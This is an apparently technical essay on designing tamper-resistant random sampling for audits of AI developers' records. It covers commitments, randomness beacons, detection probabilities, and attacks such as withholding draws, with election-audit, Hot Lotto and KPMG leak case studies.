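Each server returns a signed receipt containing the commitment, its time of arrival, the beacon value with proof of its authenticity, and the list of selected records. The developer then publishes the salt *sᵢ* and hash *hᵢ* for each selected record and hands over the record itself. The developer may add other records, but these carry a separate label so that no one mistakes a flattering record for one that the draw selected.

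Anyone with these files can check the audit offline, even after the servers have shut down. The checker confirms the signatures and the beacon value, makes sure that the selection used round *a* + 2 and that each arrival time precedes that round, and repeats the selection. It then checks that each record hashes to *hᵢ* and that *hᵢ* hashed with the salt gives *cᵢ*, and looks for missing selected records. It needs a live connection only to ask the servers whether the developer registered a different commitment for the same audit.

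Hashing in two stages is useful when the records are too sensitive to publish. A relying party can check the salts and hashes for all 100 selected records without seeing the contents, and the auditor can state in its report which hashes belong to the records it read. The relying party then has to trust how the auditor read the records, but not how it chose them. If a record is short enough to guess, though, publishing *hᵢ* reveals it, because that hash has no salt.

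### Costs and tests

Karamuk and colleagues measured the computing time on a laptop with 100,000 items. Salting and hashing the list took 0.2 seconds. Checking a receipt took 0.12 seconds in batch mode and 0.24 seconds in per-item mode, and checking the openings of 10,000 selected items took less than half a second. Hashing the underlying files runs at about 400 megabytes a second, so 10 gigabytes take 25 seconds. Each committed item takes 67 bytes and each opened one 291, so the developer with 1,000 records would publish about 67 kilobytes before the draw and 29 kilobytes after it, when 100 records are opened. The computing time is negligible compared with the time people need to read those 100 records. Size becomes a problem with very large populations, and the researchers leave a version based on Merkle trees to future work.

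They also tested how often servers disagree about the round. Three servers on a local machine received the same commitment of 20 items while the real drand beacon was running. The researchers delayed the second and third deliveries so that the gap between first and last ranged from 0 to 3 seconds. For each gap, they ran 60 trials without an anchor and 20 trials, or 60 submissions, with an anchor that took the developer's own clock into account.

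| Gap between first and last delivery | Trials in which servers used different rounds, without anchor | Submissions accepted, with anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 0.5 s | 7 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 1 s | 19 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 1.5 s | 30 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 2 s | 42 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 2.5 s | 53 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| 3 s | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Without an anchor, the share of split trials is close to the gap divided by the beacon's three-second cycle, as expected if the first delivery falls at a random point in that cycle. In 208 of the 211 split trials, the two rounds also selected different items. An ordinary network delay can therefore produce two candidate samples, and a developer could cause such a delay on purpose.

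In 630 trials with an anchor, which produced 807 accepted submissions, servers that accepted the same commitment always used the same round. This mostly confirms that the software follows its rule, because the rule leaves no room for disagreement. The tests also measured how often honest submissions fail. In some trials, the developer took its anchor from the round that a public relay server listed as the latest, which often lagged behind the schedule. Servers then accepted only 70% of immediate submissions, and all three accepted in only 39 of 70 trials. When the developer's clock was also taken into account, servers accepted 97% of submissions, and all three accepted in 126 of 140 trials. Receipts in those trials arrived after a median of 4.2 seconds.

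All servers ran in one place, so the tests did not cover delays across continents or clocks that drift apart. They also used an earlier version of the data format, with the same anchor rule. Nobody has yet deployed the current version in production. Of the 140 trials, 14 did not complete, all of them with artificial gaps of at least 2.5 seconds, which may be rare in practice. Even a small failure rate is a problem, because a developer that dislikes its sample can claim that a server failed.

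### What the sample is likely to catch

Once the draw is fair, the detection probability follows from counting. Let *n* be the number of records, *k* the number of bad ones and *m* the number that the auditor opens. There are C(*n*, *m*) possible samples, where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. A sample that misses every bad record consists entirely of clean ones, and there are C(*n* − *k*, *m*) of those. All samples are equally likely, so the probability of catching at least one bad record is

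*P* = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

The fraction is easier to compute by taking the bad records one at a time. If 10 of 1,000 records are bad and the auditor opens 100, the first bad record is missed with probability 900/1,000. Given that the first is missed, the second is missed with probability 899/999, and so on down to 891/991 for the tenth. The product, 0.347, is the probability of missing all ten, so the auditor finds at least one with probability 0.653.

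Each factor is close to 0.9, the share of records that stay closed. The formula is therefore close to 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is exact in per-item mode. The population size has almost dropped out. Karamuk and colleagues give these values for a sampling rate of 10%:

| Records | Opened | 1 bad | 5 bad | 10 bad | 50 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.416 | 0.670 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.653 | 0.996 |
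| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.651 | 0.995 |

The result varies widely along each row but hardly at all down each column. The two modes differ noticeably only when the sample is tiny and bad records are common. With 100 records, half of them bad, and a sampling rate of 1%, batch mode opens exactly one record, so its detection probability is 0.5. Per-item mode opens no records in about 37% of draws, and its detection probability is only 0.395.

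The table holds the sampling rate fixed, so the auditor's work grows with the population. If the auditor instead always opens 100 records, a given number of bad records is harder to detect in a larger population. Ten bad records among 10,000 escape about 90% of the time. A sample of 100 still has about a 64% chance of detecting bad records only if their number grows in proportion to the population, to 100 in 10,000. An opinion poll of fixed size works about as well for a large country as for a small one because it estimates a share.

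Opening a fixed percentage of records, rather than a fixed number, also keeps a developer from lowering the chance of detection by adding harmless records. If a developer adds 1,000 harmless records to a population of 1,000 that includes ten bad ones, an auditor who opens 100 records has about a 40% chance of catching at least one bad record, down from 65%. An auditor who opens 10% has to read 200 records, but the chance stays at 65%.

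Random sampling is poor at detecting a single grave violation. If one record out of 1,000 documents a decision to ignore a dangerous test result, a 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to open 950 records. If there were ten such records, opening about 260 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A better random source does not help, because if the auditor doesn't know where the one bad record is, the chance of finding it equals the share of records opened. Repeated draws do not help either, since after 22 independent samples of 10%, the chance of having found the record is about 90%, but the auditor has by then opened about 90% of the records.

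### Opening risky records more often

The auditor usually has some idea where a serious violation would be. It can divide the records into groups, called strata, and sample the riskier ones at a higher rate. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 records concern tests for dangerous capabilities. The auditor opens all 50 and draws another 50 at random from the remaining 950. It still reads 100 records, as before, but is now certain to open any bad record among the dangerous-capability tests.

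Each of the other 950 records now has a 5.3% chance of being sampled, down from 10%. If all ten bad records are among them, the detection probability falls from 65% to about 42%. If the ten were scattered at random over the whole population, it would still be 65%. Stratifying helps only to the extent that the auditor is right about where violations are more likely or more harmful, and a developer that knows the strata can move its violations to the group with the lower sampling rate.

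Moving them may not be worth much to the developer. In the inspection game, with a sanction of 9, a 5.3% chance of being caught deters a single violation that gains the developer less than 0.5. If falsifying a routine record gains less than that, the low rate is enough. Deterring a violation that gains 5 requires a rate of about 36%, far more than a uniform 10% sample provides. It therefore makes sense for the auditor to set the rate in each stratum by what a violation there would gain the developer. The auditor can then raise the rate where the harm would be severe.

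The weak point is the labelling, because a developer that decides which records count as high-risk can label a damaging one as routine. The developer has to commit to the strata before the draw so that it cannot change the labels afterwards, but this does not make the labels correct. In NIST's example of selecting officials by risk, the zero-knowledge proof ties each score to facts such as salary, which an employer or a tax office can confirm. An AI developer writes most of its own records, and a proof that a label follows from a record gives little assurance if the record is false.

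An auditor can rely less on the labels by making its own list of the dangerous-capability tests that the developer was supposed to run and checking that the high-risk stratum contains a record for each. If a record was filed in another stratum, the auditor will see that it is missing, without any sampling. In NoCherry each commitment has one sampling rate, so the developer would make a separate commitment for each stratum. Since a commitment reveals how many items it contains, outsiders would also learn the number of high-risk tests.

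Making a lone violation leave more traces also improves the odds of catching it. If hiding a skipped test means falsifying the test report, the computing log, the reviewer's approval and seven other records, *k* is ten instead of one. The same 10% sample then has a 65% chance of including a false record, though this helps only if the auditor can tell that a record is false without seeing the other nine.

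## Where does the randomness come from, and what if its source cannot be trusted?

The detection probabilities so far assume that every sample is equally likely and that nobody learns the draw too soon. Whoever runs the source of randomness may be able to break either assumption. NIST's draft standard, *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão et al., 2019), lists five aims an attacker might have: to learn a value early, to influence it, to change a past value, to give different users different values for the same moment, or to stop the service. Linking each value to earlier ones by hash deals with changes to past values, but an audit has to plan for the other four.

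A source can leak its random value before publication. If the developer learns the value early, it can prepare for the sample, and the relying party trusts a result that means little. A dishonest auditor that learns the value before publishing its selection rule can word the rule to produce the sample it wants.

A source can also steer the value, and through it the sample. This harms the relying party if the sample is steered away from bad records, and it can harm an honest developer if the sample is steered towards particular records, such as ones a competitor wants to see.

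If the source gives different parties different values, a dishonest developer can open whichever sample shows no violations. An honest developer may also fail the audit, because the sample it was given and opened doesn't match the auditor's.

If the randomness source stops, an honest developer may have to wait for an audit result that it needs before a product launch. If the audit then uses a new random value, someone who can stop the source can influence which value is used by suppressing one they have seen and don't want.

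*Breeding unicorns* (Dharanikota, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) scored such threats on five criteria, with 15 as the worst possible total. An operator leaking values early scored 14, and an operator shutting the beacon down scored 12. These are rough judgements, but the reasoning behind them also applies to audits: users are less likely to notice a biased value than a missing one, because the biased value looks legitimate.

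### The auditor's own coin

The simplest source is a random number generator on the auditor's computer. Only the auditor can predict the draw, and it can steer the draw by rerunning the generator until it gets a sample it likes. A sample of 100 misses all ten bad records about 35% of the time, so an auditor that knows where those records are and wants to spare a friendly developer needs about three runs on average to get a sample that misses them.

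The same method works against a developer. Suppose that five of the 1,000 records describe an unreleased training technique, and a rival has paid the auditor to get them. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains all five is about 1 in 110,000. A computer can draw that many samples in well under a minute, so the auditor can keep drawing until one contains all five and then present it as random. As Kelsey and colleagues note, an auditor who targets particular items may need help from an insider. The developer could not prove afterwards that the selection was rigged, so it needs a verifiable draw as much as the relying party does.

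### Dice and lotteries

Election officials faced this problem earlier, because many US states require a hand count of some ballots after an election and somebody has to choose which ones. In *The Role of Dice in Election Audits* (2006), Cordero, Wagner and Dill set out what a selection method must achieve and proposed rolling dice in public.

Nobody can predict a fair dice roll, but people can bias rolls with loaded dice or a practised throw. An official who is allowed to reject a roll because the die landed against the edge of the tray could also use that rule to reroll an unwelcome result. The rules therefore have to specify beforehand which rolls count. Cordero later reported that every method the team examined had pitfalls, some of them far from obvious. Some officials also resisted dice because they feared being associated with gambling, although others embraced them.

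Dice are slow for large samples. Choosing 100 of 1,000 records takes three rolls of a ten-sided die for each record, or about 316 rolls including the extra ones needed to replace repeats. Rescorla's *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* discusses the usual shortcut, which is to roll a short seed and have a computer expand it into a long list of selections. The seed must not be too short. Three ten-sided dice can produce only 1,000 seeds, so a developer that knew how the computer expands them could work out all 1,000 samples and put its bad records in the positions that appear in the fewest samples. Twenty dice give 10²⁰ seeds, which is too many for this to be practical.

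After Pennsylvania's November 2022 election, state officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice and entered the digits into Arlo, a program that selects batches of ballots for counties to count by hand, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania's election audit starts with a roll of the dice*. The procedure is part of a risk-limiting audit, which checks enough randomly chosen ballots to confirm the outcome. City & State PA (2022) explained that the number of ballots depends on how close the race was. For the 2020 election, The Herald Times reported that staff of a Secretary of State's office rolled a single ten-sided die 20 times.

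Dice work well for a yearly event with witnesses from opposing parties. In an audit of an AI developer, most people relying on the result would not be in the room and would have to trust a recording or those who attended. Daily draws would also require a ceremony each day.

State lotteries provide witnesses and a regular schedule, and Eastlake argued for using them because anyone who rigged one would do it for the prize. Eddie Tipton did so with Hot Lotto, a game sold in several US states. He was the information security director of the association that ran the draw, and he had written software for its random number generators. He hid code in it that made the numbers predictable on a few dates each year, and a testing laboratory certified the generator. In December 2010, a ticket he had bought in Iowa won the $16.5 million jackpot. The lottery never paid it, because the people who came forward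 to claim it would not say who had bought the ticket. Investigators later found the code in a generator from Wisconsin, and Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

On most days the machine produced ordinary random numbers, so statistical tests of its output on those days would have found nothing wrong. Certification is evidence about a device, so it gives little protection against a person who writes the device's software or has access to it later. Tipton wanted the prize, but the same code would have let him predict the seed of any audit that used numbers drawn on the dates he had programmed.

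### A beacon with one operator

The NIST beacon is also a device run by a single organisation, but it has many more safeguards. NIST combines the output of at least two random number generators, one of them based on detecting photons, so a fault in one does not ruin the result. In Kelsey and colleagues' design, the operator also inserts unpredictable outside values from time to time. Nobody can compute the beacon values that follow an outside value until that value is known, which limits how far ahead a dishonest operator could prepare.

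The operator can still see each value shortly before everyone else, and can influence it to some extent. The published value is a hash of all the other data in that minute's message, including the signature, so the operator cannot choose the value directly, but it can prepare several versions of the message and publish the one whose hash it prefers. Each version needs a new signature, and Kelsey and colleagues recommend keeping the signing key in a separate hardware module, which could limit the number of signatures. The limit would have to be strict, because an operator who knows where the ten bad records are needs only about three versions to find a sample that misses them.

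Outsiders can verify the signature and the links between values, but not that the operator used its generators properly or kept the value to itself. Kelsey and colleagues call these duties "beacon promises". Dharanikota and colleagues conclude that users have to trust NIST blindly. Including a committed secret in the seed, which NIST's own procedure allows, reduces the need for that trust.

A single operator can also fail by accident. The Algorand Foundation runs a beacon for programs on the Algorand blockchain and sends its values through three independent providers. The foundation reports in *Brief Randomness Beacon availability incident* that a configuration change nevertheless made the service unavailable for about 23 minutes. The service then took another 11 minutes to catch up.

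NIST's project page listed its beacon as online in February 2025. The standard was still a draft in January 2025, although NIST had planned to publish the final version in 2022. *A Yarn of Randomness* (Palfree, 2024) lists other public beacons: one at the University of Chile, the jointly run drand, and one under development in Singapore.

### Flipping a coin between the two parties

If the auditor and the developer distrust each other and every outside operator, they can make the random value together. The cryptographer Manuel Blum showed in the early 1980s how two people could flip a coin over the telephone. Alice commits to a bit, Bob announces his own bit, and Alice then opens her commitment. The coin is heads if the bits match and tails if they differ. Bob hasn't seen Alice's bit when he announces his, so he cannot adapt to it, and the commitment prevents Alice from changing her bit afterward.

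But Alice learns the result first. If she does not like it, she can hang up and claim the line failed. Choi (2025), in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings*, identifies this as the gap in Blum's protocol, because nobody can tell deliberate withholding from an honest failure. If Bob flips a new coin whenever Alice disappears, Alice gets her preferred side with probability 3/4, since she wins half of the time on the first flip and half of the remaining time on Bob's coin.

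Longer protocols can reduce this advantage but cannot remove it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that in any coin-flipping protocol of *r* rounds, a party controlling at least half of the participants can bias the coin by an amount of order 1/*r*. In outline, each of two parties must produce a coin even if the other quits, so each has a fallback value ready after every message. The two fallback values are independent at the start, when they match half of the time, and always match by the end. The matching rate therefore rises by 1/2 over about 2*r* messages, so at least one message must raise it by 1/(4*r*) or more. A party that quits around that message can bias the coin by an amount of that order. Making this unavoidable bias ten times smaller takes about ten times as many rounds.

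An audit can avoid the limit because it doesn't have to produce a sample after a refusal. The developer commits to a random number along with its records, the auditor publishes its own number, and then the developer reveals its number. The hash of both numbers is the seed. A developer that refuses to reveal its number fails the audit, so refusing is never better for it than being caught. An honest developer also fails if its records of the number are destroyed.

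The order of opening matters because an auditor who opened last could spare a friendly developer by claiming a technical fault and asking for a restart, which would be hard to penalize automatically. Even when the developer opens last, the protocol protects only the two parties who take part. If they collude, they can agree on both numbers in advance, and a relying party who checks the hashes will find nothing wrong.

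### What a choice between draws costs

Withholding has the same effect on detection wherever it occurs. Let *P* be the detection probability for one draw, and suppose someone who wants the developer to pass can choose among *b* independent draws. The developer is caught only if every one of the *b* samples contains a bad record. Since the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

*P_b* = *P* × *P* × … × *P* = *Pᵇ*

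One chance to withhold gives *b* = 2. The cheater can decide without seeing the second sample. It keeps the first if it is clean, and otherwise withholds it and accepts the second. In the running example, the probability of detection falls from 0.65 to 0.65², or about 0.43.

| Independent draws to choose from | Detection, 10 bad records | Detection, 50 bad records | Records to open for 65% detection of 10 bad ones |
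|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.996 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.991 | about 150 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.982 | about 205 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.965 | about 255 |

A cheater who can choose among several draws does the most harm when the audit was uncertain to begin with, and little when violations are so common that almost every sample contains one. The last column shows that an auditor who knows the value of *b* can compensate by opening more records, about two and a half times as many when the cheater has eight draws to choose from. If nobody knows how many times the cheater can try again, the auditor has to open every record to be safe.

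A hostile auditor who can choose among *b* draws benefits in a similar way. A sample of 100 has a 10% chance of containing one particular record, but the chance that at least one of *b* draws contains it is 1 − 0.9ᵇ, which is 19% for two draws and 57% for eight.

### Many contributors and the last one to reveal

The more parties contribute to the randomness, the harder it is for all of them to collude. In the common commit-reveal method, each participant commits to a random number, then all of them open their commitments, and a hash or sum of the numbers becomes the result. One honest participant is enough to make the result unpredictable during the commitment phase. But whoever opens last can compute the result before deciding whether to open, which is called the last-revealer problem.

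If the group ignores missing numbers and combines the rest, *m* colluders can wait until everyone else has opened, then withhold any subset of their own numbers to choose among 2ᵐ results. The chance of detection then falls to *P* raised to the power 2ᵐ. Ethereum's RANDAO has the same weakness, except that colluders skip blocks instead of withholding numbers.

Other values taken from blockchains or markets have related problems. Choi notes that people can manipulate stock prices and the headers of Bitcoin-style blocks. The miner who assembles a block sees its hash before publishing it and can discard the block. The miner then loses the block reward, but that is a weak deterrent if the developer would pay the miner more than the reward.

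#### Deposits

An older system from 2016, also called RANDAO, puts an explicit price on withholding. Each contributor pays a deposit and forfeits it by not opening its number. In an audit, the right size for the deposit depends on what a new draw is worth to the developer. In the inspection game, a developer that falsifies ten records gains 10 if it escapes and loses 9 if it is caught. Once it has seen a sample that would catch it, a second draw gives it a 35% chance of escaping and ending up 19 better off. That chance is worth about 6.6, so a smaller deposit would not deter it. The developer doesn't have to be a contributor, because it can pay one to withhold.

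Honest participants also lose their deposits if their connection fails. Choi adds that an attacker could cause such failures, for example by driving up transaction fees so that a victim's message does not get through in time. A fair scheme also needs deposits that grow with the square of the number of participants, so only people with plenty of money can take part.

#### Randomising the order

*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) is designed to prevent an attacker from choosing to reveal their secret last. Each participant draws a secret *s*, hashes it to get *c₁*, hashes that again to get *c₂*, and publishes only *c₂*. In the first reveal phase, everyone publishes *c₁*, and a hash of all these values determines the order in which participants must publish *s* in the second phase. The final random value is a hash of all the secrets. Nobody can compute it from the values published in the first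 phase, because *c₁* does not reveal *s*.

One participant still has to go last, and if one of ten is dishonest, it goes last 10% of the time. With one restart available, the detection probability in the example then averages 0.9 × 0.653 + 0.1 × 0.426, or about 0.63, close to the 0.65 of an honest draw. With only two participants, one of them dishonest, the average is about 0.54. A large group of colluders will often hold the last place or the last few.

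The first phase also has a last revealer, which can compute the order before it publishes *c₁* and may withdraw if it does not get the position it wants. Lee and Gee require a deposit to discourage misbehaviour, but they leave formal security proofs and an analysis of the incentives to future work. Their prototype was cheap to run. With most messages sent outside the blockchain, generating one random value with three participants cost about $4.46 in fees at average prices for the second half of 2024.

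#### Making the answer slow to compute

Another remedy is to prevent the last contributor from working out the result in time. A verifiable delay function takes a fixed number of steps that must be done one after another, so extra computers do not speed it up, but anyone can check the answer quickly. Well-known versions start with a number and repeatedly square the result.

The Unicorn protocol, which Lenstra and Wesolowski proposed in 2015, uses such a function and needs no commitments. Suppose participants can send random numbers from 12:00 to 12:10. At 12:10, the organiser hashes them together, and someone runs the result through a function that takes the fastest available machine an hour. A participant who waits until 12:09 to see the other numbers has one minute to choose its own, but testing a single candidate takes an hour. Even with a secret machine five times faster, a test would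 take 12 minutes, longer than the whole collection period.

According to Choi, this works even if all participants but one are dishonest, and it avoids Cleve's limit. A relying party that contributes its own number therefore doesn't need to trust anyone else. Dharanikota and colleagues built a beacon on this principle, assuming that everyone else, including the operator, is secretly colluding against the user. The operator publishes the inputs before starting the computation, and a Merkle tree lets each user confirm that their own number is among them.

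A customer who reads the audit a year later and did not contribute to the draw has weaker assurance, because they have to trust that at least one contributor was honest. Someone also has to run the slow computation for every draw. The method depends on an estimate of how fast the best hardware is, so the delay needs a generous margin.

Choi's protocol, Bicorn, keeps the commitments and uses the slow computation only when someone refuses to open theirs, so it is fast when everyone cooperates. However, if a colluding group holds back until all the honest participants have opened, it learns the result early while everyone else waits for the slow computation. The group cannot change the result, but the audit has to treat it as known from the moment the honest participants open.

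### A beacon that needs several operators

NoCherry uses the drand network, which also removes the last revealer's choice. Drand splits a signing key among its members so that any group that meets a minimum size, called the threshold, can sign together, but no smaller group can.

For example, suppose there are three members and the threshold is two. The private key is 5, the value of the line 5 + 3*x* at *x* = 0. Members 1, 2 and 3 hold the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone gives no information about the key. In practice, the numbers are enormous, and the members create the line together by each picking a random line and adding them up, so nobody ever knows the whole key.

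To produce a random value, the members sign the number of the current round:

1. Everyone converts the round number to the same mathematical object *h* by hashing it. A signature with the key 5 would be *h*⁵.
2. Each member computes a partial signature with its own share. Member 1 publishes *h*⁸ and member 2 publishes *h*¹¹.
3. Anyone can combine two partial signatures. Since 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, dividing (*h*⁸)² by *h*¹¹ gives *h*⁵.
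4. Anyone can check *h*⁵ against the network's public key, which is *g*⁵ for a known value *g*. A pairing, an operation *e* with the property *e*(*hˣ*, *g*) = *e*(*h*, *gˣ*), makes it possible to confirm that both exponents are the same without knowing the 5.
5. The hash of the signature is the random value.

If member 1 refuses to take part, members 2 and 3 can divide (*h*¹¹)³ by (*h*¹⁴)² and get *h*³³⁻²⁸, which is again *h*⁵. The value is the same whichever members respond, so a member cannot change it by withholding its share. If too many members withhold their shares, the value is late but still the same. Each round also has only one valid signature, so the network cannot give two users different values that both pass the check.

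Nobody can steer drand's values after the members have created the key, but enough colluding members could predict them. In this network the members sign only the round number, which everyone knows in advance, so colluders could compute values years ahead and sell them to a developer. Nobody could detect this from the published values. Raising the threshold makes prediction harder but makes the beacon easier to stop. With 20 members and a threshold of 11, it takes 11 colluders to predict a value and 10 absent members to stop the beacon. With a threshold of 16, it takes 16 colluders to predict a value, but only five absent members to stop the beacon.

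Security therefore depends on who the members are. League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* names the founding members of the consortium that runs drand: the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs and the University of Chile. They cooperate "at arm's length", which makes it less likely that one attacker controls many shares. a16z crypto, the research arm of an investment firm, considers it reasonable to assume an honest majority in such a small, vetted group. Choi is more sceptical of honest-majority assumptions in general and cites the 2022 theft of $625 million from Ronin, a blockchain network, as a case in which one failed.

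drand has been in production since August 2020. League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed the main network operating in late February 2026, with 100% uptime over the previous 90 days, and Karamuk and colleagues ran their 2026 tests against the live service. A delay would not give anyone a choice of samples if the audit rule names a round and waits for it.

### Randomness from a quantum experiment

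All these methods assume that somebody's number was unpredictable. The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy) provides physical evidence of unpredictability. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes the system.

At NIST's laboratory in Boulder, a laser creates pairs of entangled photons, which are light particles whose measured properties are linked. One photon of each pair goes to each of two stations about 110 metres apart. Each station randomly chooses one of two ways to measure its photon and records the outcome before a signal travelling at the speed of light could carry the other station's choice to it. Over many pairs, the outcomes agree in a pattern that could not occur if they had all been fixed in advance. This experiment is called a Bell test, and the pattern lets experimenters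 calculate how much unpredictability the outcomes contain without trusting a model of the equipment.

Each run takes about a minute and covers 15 million pairs. Three parties turn the raw data into 512 random bits. The university publishes its method of analysis before the experiment starts. NIST runs the experiment and publishes a hash of the data. The university checks that the data contain enough unpredictability, commits to using the next drand value, and combines that value with the data to extract the final bits. Every step goes into linked public records, so if one party tried to rewrite its history, the new version would conflict with the others' records.

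Kavuri and colleagues claim that no single party has complete control over the output. They still have to assume that the stations' choices were independent of the equipment, that the distances and clocks were accurate, and that the recording devices were faithful and secure. Outsiders cannot observe the photons, and NIST describes the assurance from a Bell test as internal, meaning it convinces the people who run the experiment. For everyone else, CURBy's main advantage is that NIST has to commit publicly to its data before it knows the drand value that will be mixed in. If the university disliked a result and withheld it, the public records would show a run with committed inputs and no output.

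During its first 40 days, the beacon completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or 99.7%. CU Boulder's *Team uses quantum mechanics to make a factory for random number generators* (2025) presented it as a public website in June of that year. The beacon's timing is awkward for audits because its detectors must be cooled and can run only about 17 hours a day. Most values took 3.5 to 5.5 minutes, but a request made while the detectors are warm takes about seven hours. The project also runs a conventional beacon that publishes every minute, which is easier to specify in an audit rule.

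### Combining sources

An audit can combine several sources by hashing their values into one seed. A single honest source can then make the seed unpredictable, provided that no contributor can act after seeing the others' values. Without that condition, adding a source can make the draw easier to manipulate. Suppose three parties each name a number below 1,000, and the last three digits of the sum select the first record. If the first two say 412 and 77, the third can say 11 and get record 500. Hashing the numbers instead of adding them stops the third party from calculating which number it needs, but it can still try different numbers until it likes the result.

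Kelsey and colleagues give a procedure for combining two beacons that publish every minute. Each message contains a commitment to a secret random value that the beacon will reveal in its next message. The user collects a message from both beacons before either reveals its secret. A minute later, the user checks each secret against its commitment and hashes the two secrets together with the published values and the audit's selection rule. A dishonest beacon must commit to its secret before seeing the honest beacon's, so it cannot choose its secret in response.

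The dishonest beacon can still refuse to publish. It can wait a few seconds for the honest beacon's secret, compute the seed, and publish nothing if the sample is unfavorable. Kelsey and colleagues tell the user to abandon the attempt when a message is missing. If the audit then tries again, the dishonest beacon has had two draws, and the probability of detection falls to 0.43. Using the honest beacon's value alone also gives it a second draw. Adding more sources increases the number of parties who can do this and makes honest failures more common. Five sources that each work 99.7% of the time are all available only 98.5% of the time.

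The audit can avoid this by having the contributors who can withhold go first and a source that cannot usefully withhold go last. The auditor commits to a secret number, and the developer then commits to its 1,000 records. The auditor reveals the number, and a drand round published after that completes the seed. If the auditor refuses to reveal its number, it does so without knowing which sample the number would have produced. If drand's members leak their value to the developer early, the developer still has to commit to its records without knowing the auditor's number. To choose the sample, a cheating developer would need the help of both the auditor and a threshold of drand's members.

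## What happens when the developer can predict the draw?

A developer that learns something about the draw in advance may be able to cheat without influencing it, by putting its violations where the auditor is unlikely to look.

In the inspection game, a violation pays only if the chance of inspection is below *g*/(*g* + *s*), which is 10% when an undetected violation gains 1 and a detected one costs 9. The developer does not compare this threshold with the auditor's average rate. It uses the chance of inspection given everything it knows at the time, which may include the calendar, the auditor's past visits and any leaked plans. If *σ* stands for that information, deterrence requires

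Pr(inspection | *σ*) > *g*/(*g* + *s*)

for every *σ* that the developer might see before it acts. The auditor's overall rate is a weighted average of these conditional probabilities, so an overall rate above the threshold guarantees deterrence in some situations but not in all of them.

Suppose the auditor inspects in 20% of months on average, but only 2% of the time in December because it is short of staff. If a violation gains the developer 1 when there is no inspection and brings a sanction of 9 when there is one, the developer's expected gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 at the average rate, but 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80 in December. A developer that can choose when to violate will wait for December, and raising the rate in the other months, even to 100%, would not change its expected gain then. To deter a violation at a 2% rate, the sanction would have to exceed 49, more than five times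 its present size.

If the developer knows for certain that no inspection is coming, a violation gains it *g*. This payoff doesn't depend on the sanction, so no sanction is large enough to deter the violation.

The auditor in this example can solve the problem without using more staff time over the year. An average monthly inspection rate of 20% amounts to 2.4 inspections a year. A rate of 11% in every month, including December, uses 1.32 of those and leaves 1.08 for months in which more is at stake.

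Records raise the same problem, because a developer that learns the sample before committing can keep its ten bad records out of it. The auditor could sometimes discard its list and draw a new one after the commitment. If it does so with probability *r*, it detects the falsification with probability 0.653*r*. A developer that gains 10 from falsifying ten records if it goes undetected, and loses 9 if it is caught, breaks even when the detection probability is 10/19, or about 53%. To deter this developer, the auditor would have to redraw more than 81% of the time, so it might as well make every draw after the commitment.

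A developer can also gain information without a leak, by studying how the auditor chooses. For example, an auditor might inspect 20 of 100 companies according to secret risk criteria. A consultant works out enough of the criteria to sort the companies into 30 with a 60% chance of inspection and 70 with a chance of about 3%. The average chance of inspection is still 20%, but 70 companies now know that they could expect to gain from a violation. If the auditor instead draws at random with published rates, a consultant can learn nothing beyond those rates.

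### The KPMG leak

The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes how KPMG, the accounting firm that revised work papers before inspections, used both leaks and forecasts to anticipate which of its audits would be inspected. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined in its 2013 inspections, and KPMG wanted better results. The PCAOB typically chose which audits to inspect through confidential internal analyses. In April 2015, KPMG hired a consultant to predict the selections for 2016. A former PCAOB official, who joined KPMG in May 2015, later gave the consultant confidential information about the selection process.

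The same official brought along the list of inspections planned for 2015. By the time he shared it, KPMG had locked the work papers for all but two of the audits, and nobody appears to have changed any. Senior staff instead had him explain to some of the partners why the PCAOB had selected their audits, which helped them tailor their answers to inspectors. Locking the files limited the damage from the leak, as a commitment would, but it could not prevent the leak from influencing the interviews.

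In June 2015, another PCAOB employee told KPMG that the board had cancelled its inspection of one audit and would not replace it, so KPMG knew that the audit had no chance of being inspected.

The 2016 leak came at a better time for KPMG. On 28 March, a PCAOB employee telephoned a former colleague at the firm and read out 13 names. KPMG had already issued its reports on these audits, but it was still within the 45 days that professional standards allowed for assembling the final files. Staff reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and proposed revisions. To hide the purpose, one partner told colleagues the work was part of a routine review of 35 banks.

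In the inspections that followed, the PCAOB made no comments about KPMG's checks on the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area in which it had often criticised the firm. It singled out two of the audits as successes that it wanted to understand better. After the leak was discovered, the board inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan allowances at six of them. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, but it suggests that advance notice had hidden a serious weakness.

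In February 2017, the firm received a list of 47 audits that were still under way. A colleague warned one partner about a coming inspection, and she suspected where the information came from. The firm's management learned of her concerns and reported the matter to the PCAOB.

According to International Tax Review's *KPMG US settles PCAOB case for $50 million*, US prosecutors charged six former KPMG executives and PCAOB employees in January 2018. The firm itself settled for $50 million in June 2019. In April 2022, the PCAOB (2022) censured KPMG's former vice chair of audit for failing to supervise the staff involved and fined him $100,000, the largest fine it had imposed on an individual in a settled case.

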